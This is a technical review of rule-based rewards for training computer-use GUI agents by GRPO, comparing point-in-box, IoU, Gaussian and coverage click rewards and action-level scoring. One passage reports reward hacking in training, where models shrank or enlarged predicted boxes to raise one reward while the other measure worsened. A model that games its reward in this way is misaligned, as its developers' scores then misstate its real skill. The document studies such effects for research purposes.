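# Rule-based rewards for clicks and actions in computer-use models, and how far step accuracy carries over to task success

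## How a model turns a screenshot into a click, and how reinforcement learning trains it

A computer-use model operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. It receives a screenshot and an instruction in ordinary language, and it outputs an action, such as clicking at a pixel position or typing text. Ordinary software carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or the step limit is reached. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a policy, which is a probability distribution over actions given the current screen and the instruction. Researchers also call these systems GUI agents, after the graphical user interface they work on.

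Since early 2025, many developers have trained computer-use models by reinforcement learning with rewards that a short program computes. The program compares one output with one stored answer, for example by checking whether a click landed inside the right button. This check takes almost no compute, but it covers only one step. A task such as booking a flight needs a long series of steps to go well enough, so the value of this training depends on how much more often a model finishes tasks when its individual steps improve.

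### One step

Take a phone screen and the instruction "Click the menu icon in the top left corner", an example from Lu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *UI-R1*, an early attempt to train a GUI agent this way. Their prompt contains the instruction, a list of five permitted action types (click, scroll, open an app, go back, input text) and a required layout, with the model's reasoning in one tagged block and its answer in another. The answer might read:

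`[action: click, coordinate: [46, 62]]`

A parser extracts the action type and the two numbers, and the phone registers a tap 46 pixels from the left edge and 62 from the top. The model generates the numbers as plain text, one token (a word, a piece of a word or a digit) at a time. The scale varies. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, use absolute pixels for models built on Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, and a scale from 0 to 1,000 for those built on its successor, Qwen3-VL. *Learn from Move* (2026) also uses the 0-to-1,000 scale and maps the numbers back to the original image before checking them. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, one unit of that scale covers almost four pixels.

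GUI grounding is finding the position that a phrase like "the menu icon" refers to. Action prediction is broader and means choosing the whole action, both its type and its arguments. In the menu example the instruction already specifies the type, so nearly all the difficulty lies in the grounding. That is typical of a low-level instruction, which names one action. Lu and colleagues contrast this with a high-level instruction, such as "Create an event for 2 PM tomorrow", which names a goal that takes several actions. Here the model has to work out that opening the menu might be a sensible next step before it can look for the menu, and another button might have worked as well. Yang and colleagues treat grounding as a special case of the low-level task.

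Some systems use one model to choose the action and another to locate it on the screen. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the task is to find the cheapest 4K monitor. A planner, which is a general-purpose model, receives the screenshot and outputs an action type (type text), a value ("4k monitor") and a description of the element (the search bar at the top of the page). A second model, the grounder, receives the description and the same screenshot and outputs the coordinates (556, 26). The software clicks there and types the words. In *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025), only actions that need a position go through the grounder, while a key press runs directly. An agent can therefore fail even when its grounder is right every time, because the planner may describe the wrong element. Gou and colleagues also point out that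 one grounding error can leave an agent stuck for the rest of the task.

### What supervised fine-tuning optimises

The older way to train such a model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce recorded answers token by token. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) writes out the loss for one step of a GUI task:

$$L = -\sum_{k} \log p(y_k \mid y_{<k},\ \text{screenshot},\ \text{history},\ \text{instruction})$$

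Here $y_k$ is the k-th token of the recorded response and $y_{<k}$ are the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to each recorded token. For grounding, the recorded answer is usually the centre of the element. Gou and colleagues used centre points for their training set of 10 million elements.

Suppose the menu icon fills a box from 24 to 68 horizontally and from 40 to 84 vertically, and the recorded answer is its center, (46, 62). A click at (48, 62) would also open the menu. But the loss penalizes it as an error, because "48" is a different string from "46" and any probability the model puts on the "8" is probability it can't put on the "6".

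The loss also does not account for the size of the error. Suppose two models write numbers digit by digit and get every token right with certainty except one digit. Model A splits its probability evenly between 46 and 48, and model B between 46 and 96. Both have the same loss, −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. All of model A's clicks open the menu, but half of model B's land 28 pixels to the right of the icon.

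Savarese and colleagues' main argument against SFT for grounding is that any point within the element is a valid click, yet training penalises every departure from the centre. They blame this mismatch for weak results on crowded, high-resolution screens. *GUI-Actor* (2025) raises the same objection and drops written coordinates. It instead trains the model to select image patches and counts every patch that overlaps the target box as correct.

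How much the mismatch costs in practice is less clear. A model that fits its training data perfectly would click the exact centre every time, which is a perfectly good click, so the harm can only come while the model is still imperfect. *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) tried to repair the loss directly. One variant gave partial credit to neighbouring digits, so that "4" and "6" counted as nearly right when the target was "5", and another weighted the hundreds, tens and units differently. Neither displaced plain text output with the ordinary token loss, which trained effectively. (Credit for neighbouring digits is only a partial repair anyway, since 49 and 50 differ in both digits.)

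### Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of learning to reproduce a recorded string. Something scores those answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A score from a fixed rule that compares the output with a stored answer is called a verifiable reward. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, use the term more broadly, for any reward computed from observable evidence about the task, and they warn against assuming that such rewards are complete or impossible to game.

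The simplest rule for clicks gives a reward of 1 if the point lies inside the target box and 0 otherwise, though other rules score overlap or distance. Under the simplest rule, (46, 62) and (48, 62) both get 1, and (96, 62) gets 0. Models A and B from the example above now get average rewards of 1 and 0.5.

Training can follow the slope of the token loss directly, but a 0-or-1 reward usually stays the same when a click moves by one pixel, so the training algorithm has to learn from samples. The usual choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, typically trains a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect, and an answer counts as good only if it beats the estimate. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several answers to the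 same prompt as its estimate, which saves the memory and computation of a second network. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with GRPO and rule-based rewards, made the method popular in early 2025.

One round of GRPO on one training example goes as follows.

1. The model samples a group of N answers to the same screenshot and instruction, with enough randomness that they differ. DeepSeekMath samples 64 per question, DeepSeek-R1 16, and Yang and colleagues 8.
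2. The rule gives each answer a reward, $r_1$ to $r_N$.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

4. An update to the model's weights raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, in proportion to its size.

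Say the model samples eight clicks for the menu icon and two land inside the box. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each hit then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each miss has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The two hits together weigh as much as the six misses, 3.46 on each side. (This is the standard deviation as Savarese and colleagues define it, dividing by N. *RAISE* (2026), which uses GRPO to train models that write access-control policies, takes the sample standard deviation, which divides by N − 1 and would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

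With 0-or-1 rewards, the advantages depend only on the share of hits. If one click in a group of eight hits, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven misses gets −0.38. If seven hit, each hit gets +0.38 and the one miss gets −2.65. The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in absolute value, and if all eight clicks hit or all eight miss, every advantage is zero. Raising the reward for a hit from 1 to 10 would leave every advantage unchanged, because the standard deviation would also grow tenfold.

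Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If the model wrote a hundred tokens of reasoning before a lucky click, training makes all hundred more likely along with the coordinates, whether or not they contributed to the result.

Two devices keep the update in check. The first is a clip on the ratio ρ between an answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the model that sampled it. The objective uses

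$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

If ε is 0.2, for example, raising the probability of a hit by more than 20% adds nothing further to the objective. The clip matters when the model has changed since it generated the samples. DeepSeekMath makes only one update per batch of samples, so the ratio is always 1 and the clip has no effect. DeepSeek-R1's training draws 8,192 answers at a time and splits them into 16 smaller batches, so the model has already changed 15 times when it trains on the last batch.

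The other device is the KL penalty, a term that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one training started from. A coefficient β sets its strength. DeepSeekMath uses 0.04, DeepSeek-R1 uses 0.001, and the grounding stage of *Learn from Move* uses 0.01. Savarese and colleagues leave the penalty out of their objective, as does much recent work.

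SFT and GRPO are similar enough that DeepSeekMath describes both with one formula, in which each update is a weighted sum of terms that raise or lower the probabilities of token strings. In SFT, the strings come from recorded data and every weight is 1. In GRPO, the model generates the strings, and the weight depends on the advantage, so it can be negative and lower a string's probability. SFT can therefore teach a model an answer it would never have produced on its own, while GRPO can only reweight answers that appear in the samples.

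Many developers therefore use both SFT and reinforcement learning. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes SFT followed by GRPO with a point-in-box reward and a check on the output format. *Learn from Move* runs GRPO on 10,000 grounding instructions that were held out from SFT. *BiGrounder* (November 2026) also starts with SFT, then gives clicks a reward of 1 or 0. Lu and colleagues skip SFT and apply GRPO directly to a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

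### What the benchmarks measure

The simplest tests score single clicks. *SeeClick* (2024) introduced ScreenSpot, which has more than 600 screenshots from phones, desktops and websites, and 1,272 instructions with a target box for each. A click counts as correct if it falls inside the box. A model rewarded by the same point-in-box rule is therefore trained on the measure the test uses. ScreenSpot-v2 has the same number of instructions, with wrong and ambiguous labels corrected by hand, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025).

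*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is much harder. Experienced users of professional software such as Photoshop and AutoCAD captured their own full screens, which yielded 1,581 instructions. The average target takes up 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, that is the area of a square about 76 pixels wide.

AndroidControl and Multimodal-Mind2Web test models on recorded steps. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) describes how annotators for AndroidControl wrote down a goal ("Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am"), carried it out on a phone and described each action along the way. Each step therefore has a high-level instruction (the goal) and a low-level one (the description of the action), and papers usually report a score for each. *SE-GA* (2026) reports that the dataset contains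 over 15,000 demonstrations in 833 apps. Multimodal-Mind2Web is a similar dataset for websites. Both are offline evaluations. The model receives a recorded screen, and its action is compared with the stored one. It then receives the next recorded screen, regardless of the action it chose. Step accuracy is the share of actions that match. Papers on AndroidControl often call this "success rate", which is easy to confuse with the share of whole tasks completed.

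Measuring that share, the task success rate, requires an online evaluation, in which the model acts in a running environment and the test checks the result. *AndroidWorld* (2024) provides such an environment for Android phones, and OSWorld, updated as OSWorld-Verified, provides one for desktop computers. Online-Mind2Web sets tasks on live websites. In all three, a wrong click leads to a screen that no annotator chose, and the model has to continue from there. It can press "back" and try again, and a task completed that way still counts.

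## Scoring a click: inside the box, overlap of boxes, or distance from the centre

The rule in the menu-icon example gave 1 for a click inside the target box and 0 for any other. Researchers have also scored clicks by how much a predicted box overlaps the annotated one, and by how far the click lands from the target's centre. All these rules give a perfect answer full marks and a very wrong one little or nothing. They differ near the edge of the target, and some require the model to output a box instead of a point, which complicates comparisons between published experiments.

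The examples below all use one button, 100 pixels wide and 40 high, whose box spans x = 500 to 600 and y = 200 to 240. Its centre is (550, 220).

### Inside the box

For a click at $(x, y)$ and a target box with corners $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, the point-in-box reward is

$$R_{\text{hit}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 \le x \le x_2 \text{ and } y_1 \le y \le y_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

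The model only has to write two numbers. Lu and colleagues, *GTA1* and the *MAI-UI Technical Report* all use the rule in this form. Other models write a box as four numbers, and the rule tests the centre of that box. *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) and *GUI-G²* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) both use this version. A model that writes a box can get its size wrong as well as its position.

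*GTA1* criticises supervised fine-tuning for penalising valid clicks that miss the centre. The same criticism applies to any reward that falls with distance from the centre, and it is the main argument for the binary rule, which gives every click on the button the same reward.

In practice the binary rule still favours the centre somewhat, because GRPO samples several clicks and they scatter. Suppose the clicks scatter horizontally with a standard deviation of 20 pixels. About 99% land inside the button if the model aims at the middle, but only 69% do if it aims at x = 590. So training with the binary rule also moves the aim inward, but this effect fades as the model becomes more precise and aiming off-centre causes fewer misses.

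### Overlap of boxes

Intersection over union (IoU) compares a predicted box $P$ with the annotated box $G$:

$$\text{IoU}(P, G) = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap G)}{\text{area}(P \cup G)}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much the predicted box overlaps the target box, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical boxes. It is a standard score in general image grounding and object detection, where the aim is to outline an object rather than click on it. The model must output all four coordinates of the box. Zhou and colleagues use the IoU itself as a reward, while Lu and colleagues and Tang and colleagues tested a version that gives 1 if the IoU exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

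Any prediction that passes the IoU threshold of 0.5 also passes the point-in-box test. If the centre of the predicted box lies outside the target, less than half of the box can overlap the target, so the IoU must be below 0.5. However, a prediction can pass the point-in-box test and fail the threshold. For example, a box of 20 by 8 pixels in the exact middle of the button would produce a perfect click, but its IoU is 160/4,000, or 0.04. Thresholded overlap is therefore stricter than the point-in-box rule only about the shape of the box, which an agent doesn't need in order to click.

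### Distance from the centre

A dense reward varies continuously with the quality of the click. Tang and colleagues use a Gaussian, the bell curve of statistics, in two dimensions:

$$R_{\text{gauss}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(x - c_x)^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{(y - c_y)^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right)$$

Here $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre of the target box, and the spreads $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set how fast the score falls in each direction. Tang and colleagues set them to half the target's width and half its height, so a large button tolerates larger errors than a small icon. The score is 1 at the centre and never quite reaches 0. Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WinDOM*, use the same formula with the same spreads to train a model of 2 billion parameters, and add 0.1 for any output that parses. (They describe their reward as "a single deterministic point-in-box check", but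 the formula pays for clicks outside the box as well.)

A point is enough to compute this score. Tang and colleagues ask for a box because they add a second term, which they call coverage. It turns the predicted box and the target box into two Gaussians and measures how much these overlap:

$$R_{\text{cov}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{8}\,\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det \Sigma}{\sqrt{\det \Sigma_P \,\det \Sigma_G}}\right)$$

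$\Delta$ is the offset between the two centres, $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_G$ hold the squared spreads of the two boxes, and $\Sigma$ is their average. The part with $\Delta$ lowers the score for a displaced box, and the logarithm lowers it for a box of the wrong size or shape. The total reward is the plain sum of the two terms.

For the button, the spreads are 50 and 20 pixels. A click at (595, 238) is 45 pixels right of the centre and 18 below it, or 0.9 spreads in each direction, so it scores exp(−½(0.81 + 0.81)), about 0.44. A click at (605, 220) is level with the centre and 1.1 spreads to the right, so it scores exp(−½ × 1.21), about 0.55. The second click scores higher even though it misses the button by five pixels and the first click lands on it.

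This happens because the button is a rectangle, while the lines of equal Gaussian score are ellipses. A click at the middle of a side scores 0.61 and one at a corner scores 0.37, so a click that scores between those values may be a hit or a miss. About a fifth of the button's area, near the corners, scores lower than a miss just outside the middle of a side.

This ordering matters because GRPO only compares answers within a group. If these two clicks were the whole group, the miss would get an advantage of +1 and the hit −1, and the update would make the miss more likely. The point-in-box rule would reverse the signs.

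The table gives the scores of five predicted boxes under each rule. Plain IoU also scores the miss higher than the hit, and only the first box passes the 0.5 threshold.

| Predicted box | Point-in-box | IoU | Gaussian | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right size, 20 pixels too far right | 1 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Right size, centred on (595, 238) | 1 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Right size, centred on (605, 220) | 0 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
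| 20 by 8 pixels, centred on the button | 1 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 200 by 80 pixels, centred on the button | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The reversal probably does harm only while clicks fall near the corners. The Gaussian is highest at the centre, so a model that keeps increasing its reward ends up hitting the button anyway. A simple fix is to add the point-in-box reward to the Gaussian, so that every hit scores at least 1.37 and every miss at most 0.61.

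### When every sample hits or every sample misses

The main argument for dense rewards is that the binary rule provides no learning signal when all eight clicks in a group hit or all eight miss. If a model hits a given target with probability p, and the samples are independent, the probability of such a group is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and 66% when it is 0.95. A dense reward can still give the clicks in these groups different scores. If all eight miss the button, the nearest miss gets the highest advantage, and over many updates the clicks can move towards the target. Li Chen and colleagues chose their Gaussian reward to keep some variation in the rewards when most samples already land inside the target.

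A dense reward helps GRPO by ranking the sampled clicks. GRPO weights the gradient of the model's probabilities by the advantages and never uses the gradient of the reward with respect to the click's position, so the reward's smoothness itself does not help. Tang and colleagues therefore speak loosely when they describe the benefit as smooth gradients everywhere on the screen, in contrast to a cliff at the edge of the box.

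Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies small differences in score, sometimes too much. Suppose four clicks land on the centre of the button and four land 25 pixels to the side, where the Gaussian score is 0.88. The advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for four hits and four misses under the binary rule. Training then corrects a harmless offset as strongly as a real error, which is the objection from *GTA1* again.

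Far from the target, the Gaussian has the opposite problem. A click 290 pixels to the right of the button's centre is 5.8 spreads away and scores about 0.00000005. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify even differences this small, but Li Chen and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant were 0.0001, say, such differences would be negligible next to it. The coverage term falls off more slowly. For two boxes of equal size, it is a Gaussian with twice the spread and still gives 0.015 at the same distance. Part of its value may therefore come from ranking distant misses, although Tang and colleagues designed it to judge the extent of the box.

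### How training exploits the size of the box

Lu and colleagues ran an early comparison of overlap and point-in-box rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B by GRPO on 136 phone examples, 101 of them clicks. One version output a point and earned the point-in-box reward. The other output a box and earned 1 if its IoU exceeded 0.5. The rewards for action type and format were the same for both. The point version was better at locating the elements to click, as Lu and colleagues had expected, since an agent needs to act in the right place but doesn't need to outline the element. However, the test changed the output and the rule together, and because the IoU threshold is stricter, the box version would also have had more groups in which no sample earned anything. The test gives little evidence about IoU as a continuous score.

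Zhou and colleagues tested how the two rewards affect the predicted boxes. They trained the same base model on 900 examples, 300 each from phones, websites and desktop programs, with eight samples per example and no KL penalty, and tracked accuracy, IoU and box size on ScreenSpot during training. With the point-in-box reward alone, accuracy rose, but the boxes shrank until they were smaller than the targets, and IoU fell later in training. With the IoU reward alone, IoU rose, but the boxes grew well beyond the targets and accuracy fell. Zhou and colleagues call both results reward hacking, meaning that training improved the rewarded measure while the other got worse.

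IoU favours large boxes when the model is unsure of the position, because a larger box can score higher if its centre is misplaced. Suppose the predicted centre sits on the lower right corner of the button, at (600, 240). A box of the correct size overlaps a quarter of the button and has an IoU of 1,000/7,000, or 0.14. A box twice as wide and twice as high covers the whole button and has an IoU of 4,000/16,000, or 0.25.

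The shrinking is harder to explain, because the point-in-box reward depends only on the box's centre, not its size. Zhou and colleagues attribute the shrinking to how GRPO selects among its samples. Small boxes tend to sit on the core of the target, so their centres hit more often, and the updates reinforce small size along with accuracy.

Enlarged boxes are the more serious of the two effects, because they came with worse clicks. Shrunken boxes don't hurt an agent that clicks the centre, and accuracy went up with them.

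Simply adding the two rewards did not fix the problem, since one of them could still dominate training. Zhou and colleagues' remedy is a third term that compares the edges of the two boxes:

$$R_{\text{box}} = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{m_L} + \frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_T} + \frac{1}{m_B}}, \qquad m_L = 1 - \frac{|\hat{x}_1 - x_1|}{W}$$

Here $m_L$ measures how closely the left edges match, with $\hat{x}_1$ for the predicted edge, $x_1$ for the annotated one and $W$ for the width of the image. The right, top and bottom edges have matching scores of the same form, with the image's height in place of its width for the last two. The reward is the harmonic mean of the four scores. The full reward is

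$$R = R_{\text{hit}} + 0.25\,\text{IoU} + 0.125\,R_{\text{box}}$$

Adding the extra term improved both accuracy and IoU and brought the boxes closer to the annotated sizes. The term failed completely when used on its own, and the model stopped producing output in the correct format. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the term rewards bad predictions too highly, and the arithmetic supports this. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a box of the right size that is 300 pixels too far to the right still gets a reward of 0.92.

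By the same arithmetic, it is a little puzzling that adding $R_{\text{box}}$ helps. Doubling the width and height of a box around the example button lowers $R_{\text{box}}$ by only 0.02 on that screen, which lowers the total reward by 0.003. The same change lowers the total by 0.19 through the IoU term. $R_{\text{box}}$ must matter more for large elements or small screens, or help in some way other than by penalizing boxes of the wrong size.

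The final model, GUI-G1-3B, reached 90.3% on ScreenSpot and 37.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro after training on 17,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues also changed the prompt and the GRPO objective for that model, so these scores do not show the effect of the reward alone.

Asking for a point removes the loophole, because a point has no size. *GTA1* tests the effect of reintroducing a box. With the point-in-box reward alone, its 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, 92.4% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 67.7% on OSWorld-G, a grounding benchmark of Linux desktop screens. Adding an IoU reward lowered these scores to 42.2%, 89.2% and 59.2%. This is the clearest published evidence here against using overlap as a training signal for clicks, and the losses are largest on the two harder benchmarks.

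### Do dense rewards beat the binary rule?

The evidence for dense rewards comes mainly from Tang and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for one pass over about 100,000 grounding examples from phones, desktops and websites, with eight samples per instruction and a KL coefficient of 0.04. The model predicted a box, which counted as correct if its centre fell inside the target. The table gives accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 for different rewards.

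| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| IoU above 0.5 | 85.8 |
| Point-in-box plus IoU above 0.5 | 86.5 |
| Point-in-box | 87.4 |
| Gaussian with one fixed spread for all targets | 87.8 |
| Gaussian inside the box, 0 outside | 88.4 |
| Coverage term alone | 90.2 |
| Gaussian point term alone | 92.1 |
| Gaussian point term plus coverage | 93.3 |

The full reward beats point-in-box by 5.9 points. The Gaussian point term alone beats it by 4.7 points, which is a cleaner comparison because both use only the centre of the predicted box. Most of the benefit seems to come from scoring the misses, since grading the hits but giving misses zero reward gains only one point over the binary rule. A dense reward is not enough by itself, because the version with a fixed spread did about as badly as the binary one.

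Tang and colleagues also picked ten test items that the model initially got wrong and measured how far its clicks landed from the target's centre during training. With the Gaussian reward, the average distance fell steadily from 290 to 150 pixels. With the binary rewards, it swung between 200 and 400 pixels and showed no lasting improvement.

These are large differences, but the binary runs look suspiciously weak. Tang and colleagues list the base model at 88.8% on ScreenSpot-v2 before any of this training, so all three binary rewards appear to have made it worse. Too little signal can't easily explain that, because a reward that teaches nothing should leave a model roughly where it started. (Lu and colleagues list the same base model at 82.6%, and by that figure 87.4% is a solid gain. Such a gap for one model suggests that prompts and test procedures matter a good deal.)

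In a control experiment in the same paper, Tang and colleagues replaced the reward with random numbers between 0 and 1, and accuracy fell from 90.6% to 87.9% over 3,000 steps. That model still finished half a point above the one trained on whether its clicks hit the target, which adds to the doubt. When the random reward was either 0 or 1, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.5%.

The ablations also appear to include an accidental repeat. Tang and colleagues report 93.3% for their standard setting, whose spreads are half the target's width and height, and 91.43% for a "1σ" variant that they define in exactly the same way. If the two runs were the same, results can vary by almost two points without any change of reward. That variation would be too small to explain the 4.7-point gap, but it could explain the 1.2 points that coverage adds.

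Weak results from a first attempt at reinforcement learning are not unusual in this field. *GuirlVG* (2025) found that naive reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning under matched conditions, then varied hyperparameters, prompts and other settings to find a version that worked. The point-in-box runs in Tang and colleagues' comparison may have needed similar tuning.

By contrast, the *MAI-UI Technical Report*, from Alibaba, says in one sentence that dense rewards performed about as well as point-in-box, and that its developers kept the simpler rule. It gives no figures and does not name the dense formulas they tried. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *POINTS-GUI-G*, also use the binary rule but don't test a dense one against it. Their 8-billion-parameter model scores 95.7% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 59.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro. They list MAI-UI's 8-billion-parameter model at 95.2%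 and 65.8%, and the GUI-G² model at 93.3% and 47.5%. These models differ in their base models and data as well as their rewards, so the ranking can't show that the binary rule is better. It does show that models trained with the rule can be much more accurate than Tang and colleagues' results with it.

The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement, most plausibly in how the model was trained before reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues applied GRPO directly to a general-purpose model. MAI-UI and POINTS-GUI-G first used supervised fine-tuning on grounding data, which for POINTS-GUI-G included the task of writing an element's centre point. A model that has already learned to aim at centres has less to gain from a reward for doing so.

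The choice of examples matters too. Zhao and colleagues had their model try each task eight times before training and kept only those it passed between 0% and 75% of the time, to avoid groups with no gradient. This removes many of the uniform groups in which a dense reward has its advantage. Tang and colleagues mention no such filter. Their base model was already accurate on ordinary screens, so many of their 100,000 examples may have produced eight hits and given the binary-reward runs no gradient. That can't fully explain the gain from a dense reward, though, because in their ablation most of it came from scoring the misses.

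Noisy data should favour the binary rule over the Gaussian. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* puts the share of faulty instructions in open grounding datasets at about 23%. If the annotated box surrounds the wrong element, a competent model will usually miss it with all eight samples. The binary rule then gives every sample an advantage of zero, so the bad example does no harm, whereas a Gaussian reinforces whichever click came closest to the wrong element. GTA1 uses the binary rule but still cleans its data, discarding any example whose annotated box has an IoU below 0.3 with every element that a separate detector finds on the screen.

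"Dense" rewards can use many formulas. Tang and colleagues got between 87.8% and 93.3% with different Gaussian rewards that scored clicks everywhere on the screen. They also compare their model with SE-GUI and LPO, two earlier models of similar size that use plain distance-based rewards and reach 90.3% and 90.5% on ScreenSpot-v2. GTA1's 7-billion-parameter model, which uses the binary rule, beats both. If MAI-UI's developers tried a simple distance reward or a Gaussian with a poorly chosen spread, a tie with point-in-box would be roughly the expected result.

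A dense reward with well-chosen spreads probably helps a model that still misses often and trains on unfiltered data, but it probably adds little after supervised training and filtering. To settle this, researchers would have to test both rewards from both starting points on the same data, and none of these studies reports doing so.

### Rewards for zooming and refinement

Some systems from 2026 process the screen more than once, which gives the reward more things to score. *GUI-C²* (2026) trains a model to output both a click and a box, and the box helps determine whether a refinement stage follows. The point-in-box rule scores the click, IoU scores the box, and a small extra term checks the format. The refinement stage has its own reward and separate advantages, so its reward does not alter the score of the final click. Scoring overlap is useful here because a box of the wrong size can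 send the system into the wrong stage.

*GUI-Eyes* (2026) trains a model to use tools for inspecting the screenshot. It rewards tool use with two terms, one for the distance from the predicted point to the centre of the target box and one for IoU. It scales the distance by the box's diagonal, so the distance score falls equally in every direction. For the example button, clicks 30 pixels to the right of the centre and 30 pixels above it get the same distance score, although only the first lands on the button.

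Zooming can also improve accuracy without its own reward. After training, MAI-UI can run a second pass that crops the screenshot to half its width and height around the first predicted point, enlarges the crop and predicts the position again. This raised its best score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 67.9% to 73.5%.

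## Scoring a whole action: type, target element, text and output format

A click reward scores a position, but an agent must also choose whether to click, and many of its steps are scrolls, typed words or presses of the back button. To reward the whole action, a program extracts it from the model's output, compares its type with the recorded type, checks any argument that type needs, and combines the results into one number. Under the simplest rule for combining them, GRPO can reinforce a click that misses its target.

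### Reading the output

Most developers reward an output simply for being readable, but this format reward varies in strictness. Lu and colleagues give it when the reasoning and the answer are each inside their required tags. Yang and colleagues also require the answer to parse as JSON, a common notation for structured data, with the expected fields. *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026), which presents a method for training phone agents, requires the output to contain exactly one valid action.

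A strict format check can reject a correct click. In the starting set-up of *GuirlVG*, an output scored 0 if it lacked one closing tag or wrote its coordinates in round brackets instead of square ones. A softer version gives part of the format credit for each tag and reads coordinates in any style. With this version, accuracy on ScreenSpot after 500 training steps rose from 79.2% to 79.9%. The gain is small compared with the effect of changing the group size from 6 to 8, which lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

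The format reward usually stops affecting training once the model has learned the layout. If every sample in a group parses, the reward adds the same amount to each, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. *MobileForge* (2026), a method for adapting phone agents without human annotation, logs malformed outputs but leaves format out of the reward. This probably loses little, because a program can't read a type or position from an output it can't parse, so that output gets no reward anyway.

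### Checking the type and its arguments

The type check gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. It requires a fixed list of action types. Lu and colleagues allow five types, and Yang and colleagues allow thirteen. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-R1*, trained one model on data from Windows, Linux, macOS, Android and the web, so they first mapped every platform's actions onto nine shared types. Without such a unified action space, the same gesture could have two names, and a correct answer could fail the match.

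Most of these rewards score clicks with the point-in-box rule, which needs a box that many recordings lack. *GUI-Shift* (2025) looks the box up in the view hierarchy, the phone's record of the elements on screen. Yang and colleagues asked a larger vision-language model to draw a box around the described target, and dropped the step if the recorded click fell outside it. Lu and colleagues avoided the problem by taking clicks from ScreenSpot and only the other actions from AndroidControl.

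Typed text is harder to score, since "4k monitor" and "4K monitors" would do equally well in a search bar. Luo and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both use an F1 score. In its word-level form it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in the output} + \text{words in the stored text}}$$

and the text passes if the score exceeds 0.5. If the stored text is "flights to Boston", the output "Boston flights" scores 4/5 and passes. So does "flights to Denver", with 4/6, although it would ruin the task. The output "monitors" scores 0 against "monitor". The threshold therefore forgives extra words in a long query but not a harmless variation in a short one.

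*The Next Screenshot Knows* instead uses edit similarity, which is based on the number of characters that would have to change. If the program divides that number by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1, "monitors" scores 0.88 and "flights to Denver" 0.65. This ranks them better, but the wrong city still gets most of the credit.

Scroll direction is usually scored by exact match, as in *HiconAgent* (2025), which also gives full argument credit to actions without arguments, such as "back", once the type is right. However, *AgentCPM-GUI* (2025) reports that its agent and another, UI-TARS, define scroll directions oppositely, so "up" in one means "down" in the other. If a developer mixed their data without converting it, the rule would reward scrolling the wrong way.

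Some rewards don't check these arguments. Lu and colleagues don't score text or scroll direction, because misplaced clicks were the most common argument error when the instruction named the action. *AutoWebWorld* (2026), which generates artificial websites for training, checks the position of clicks and hovers but only the action type for everything else, so typing the wrong text earns the same reward as typing the right text.

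### Naming an element instead of a pixel

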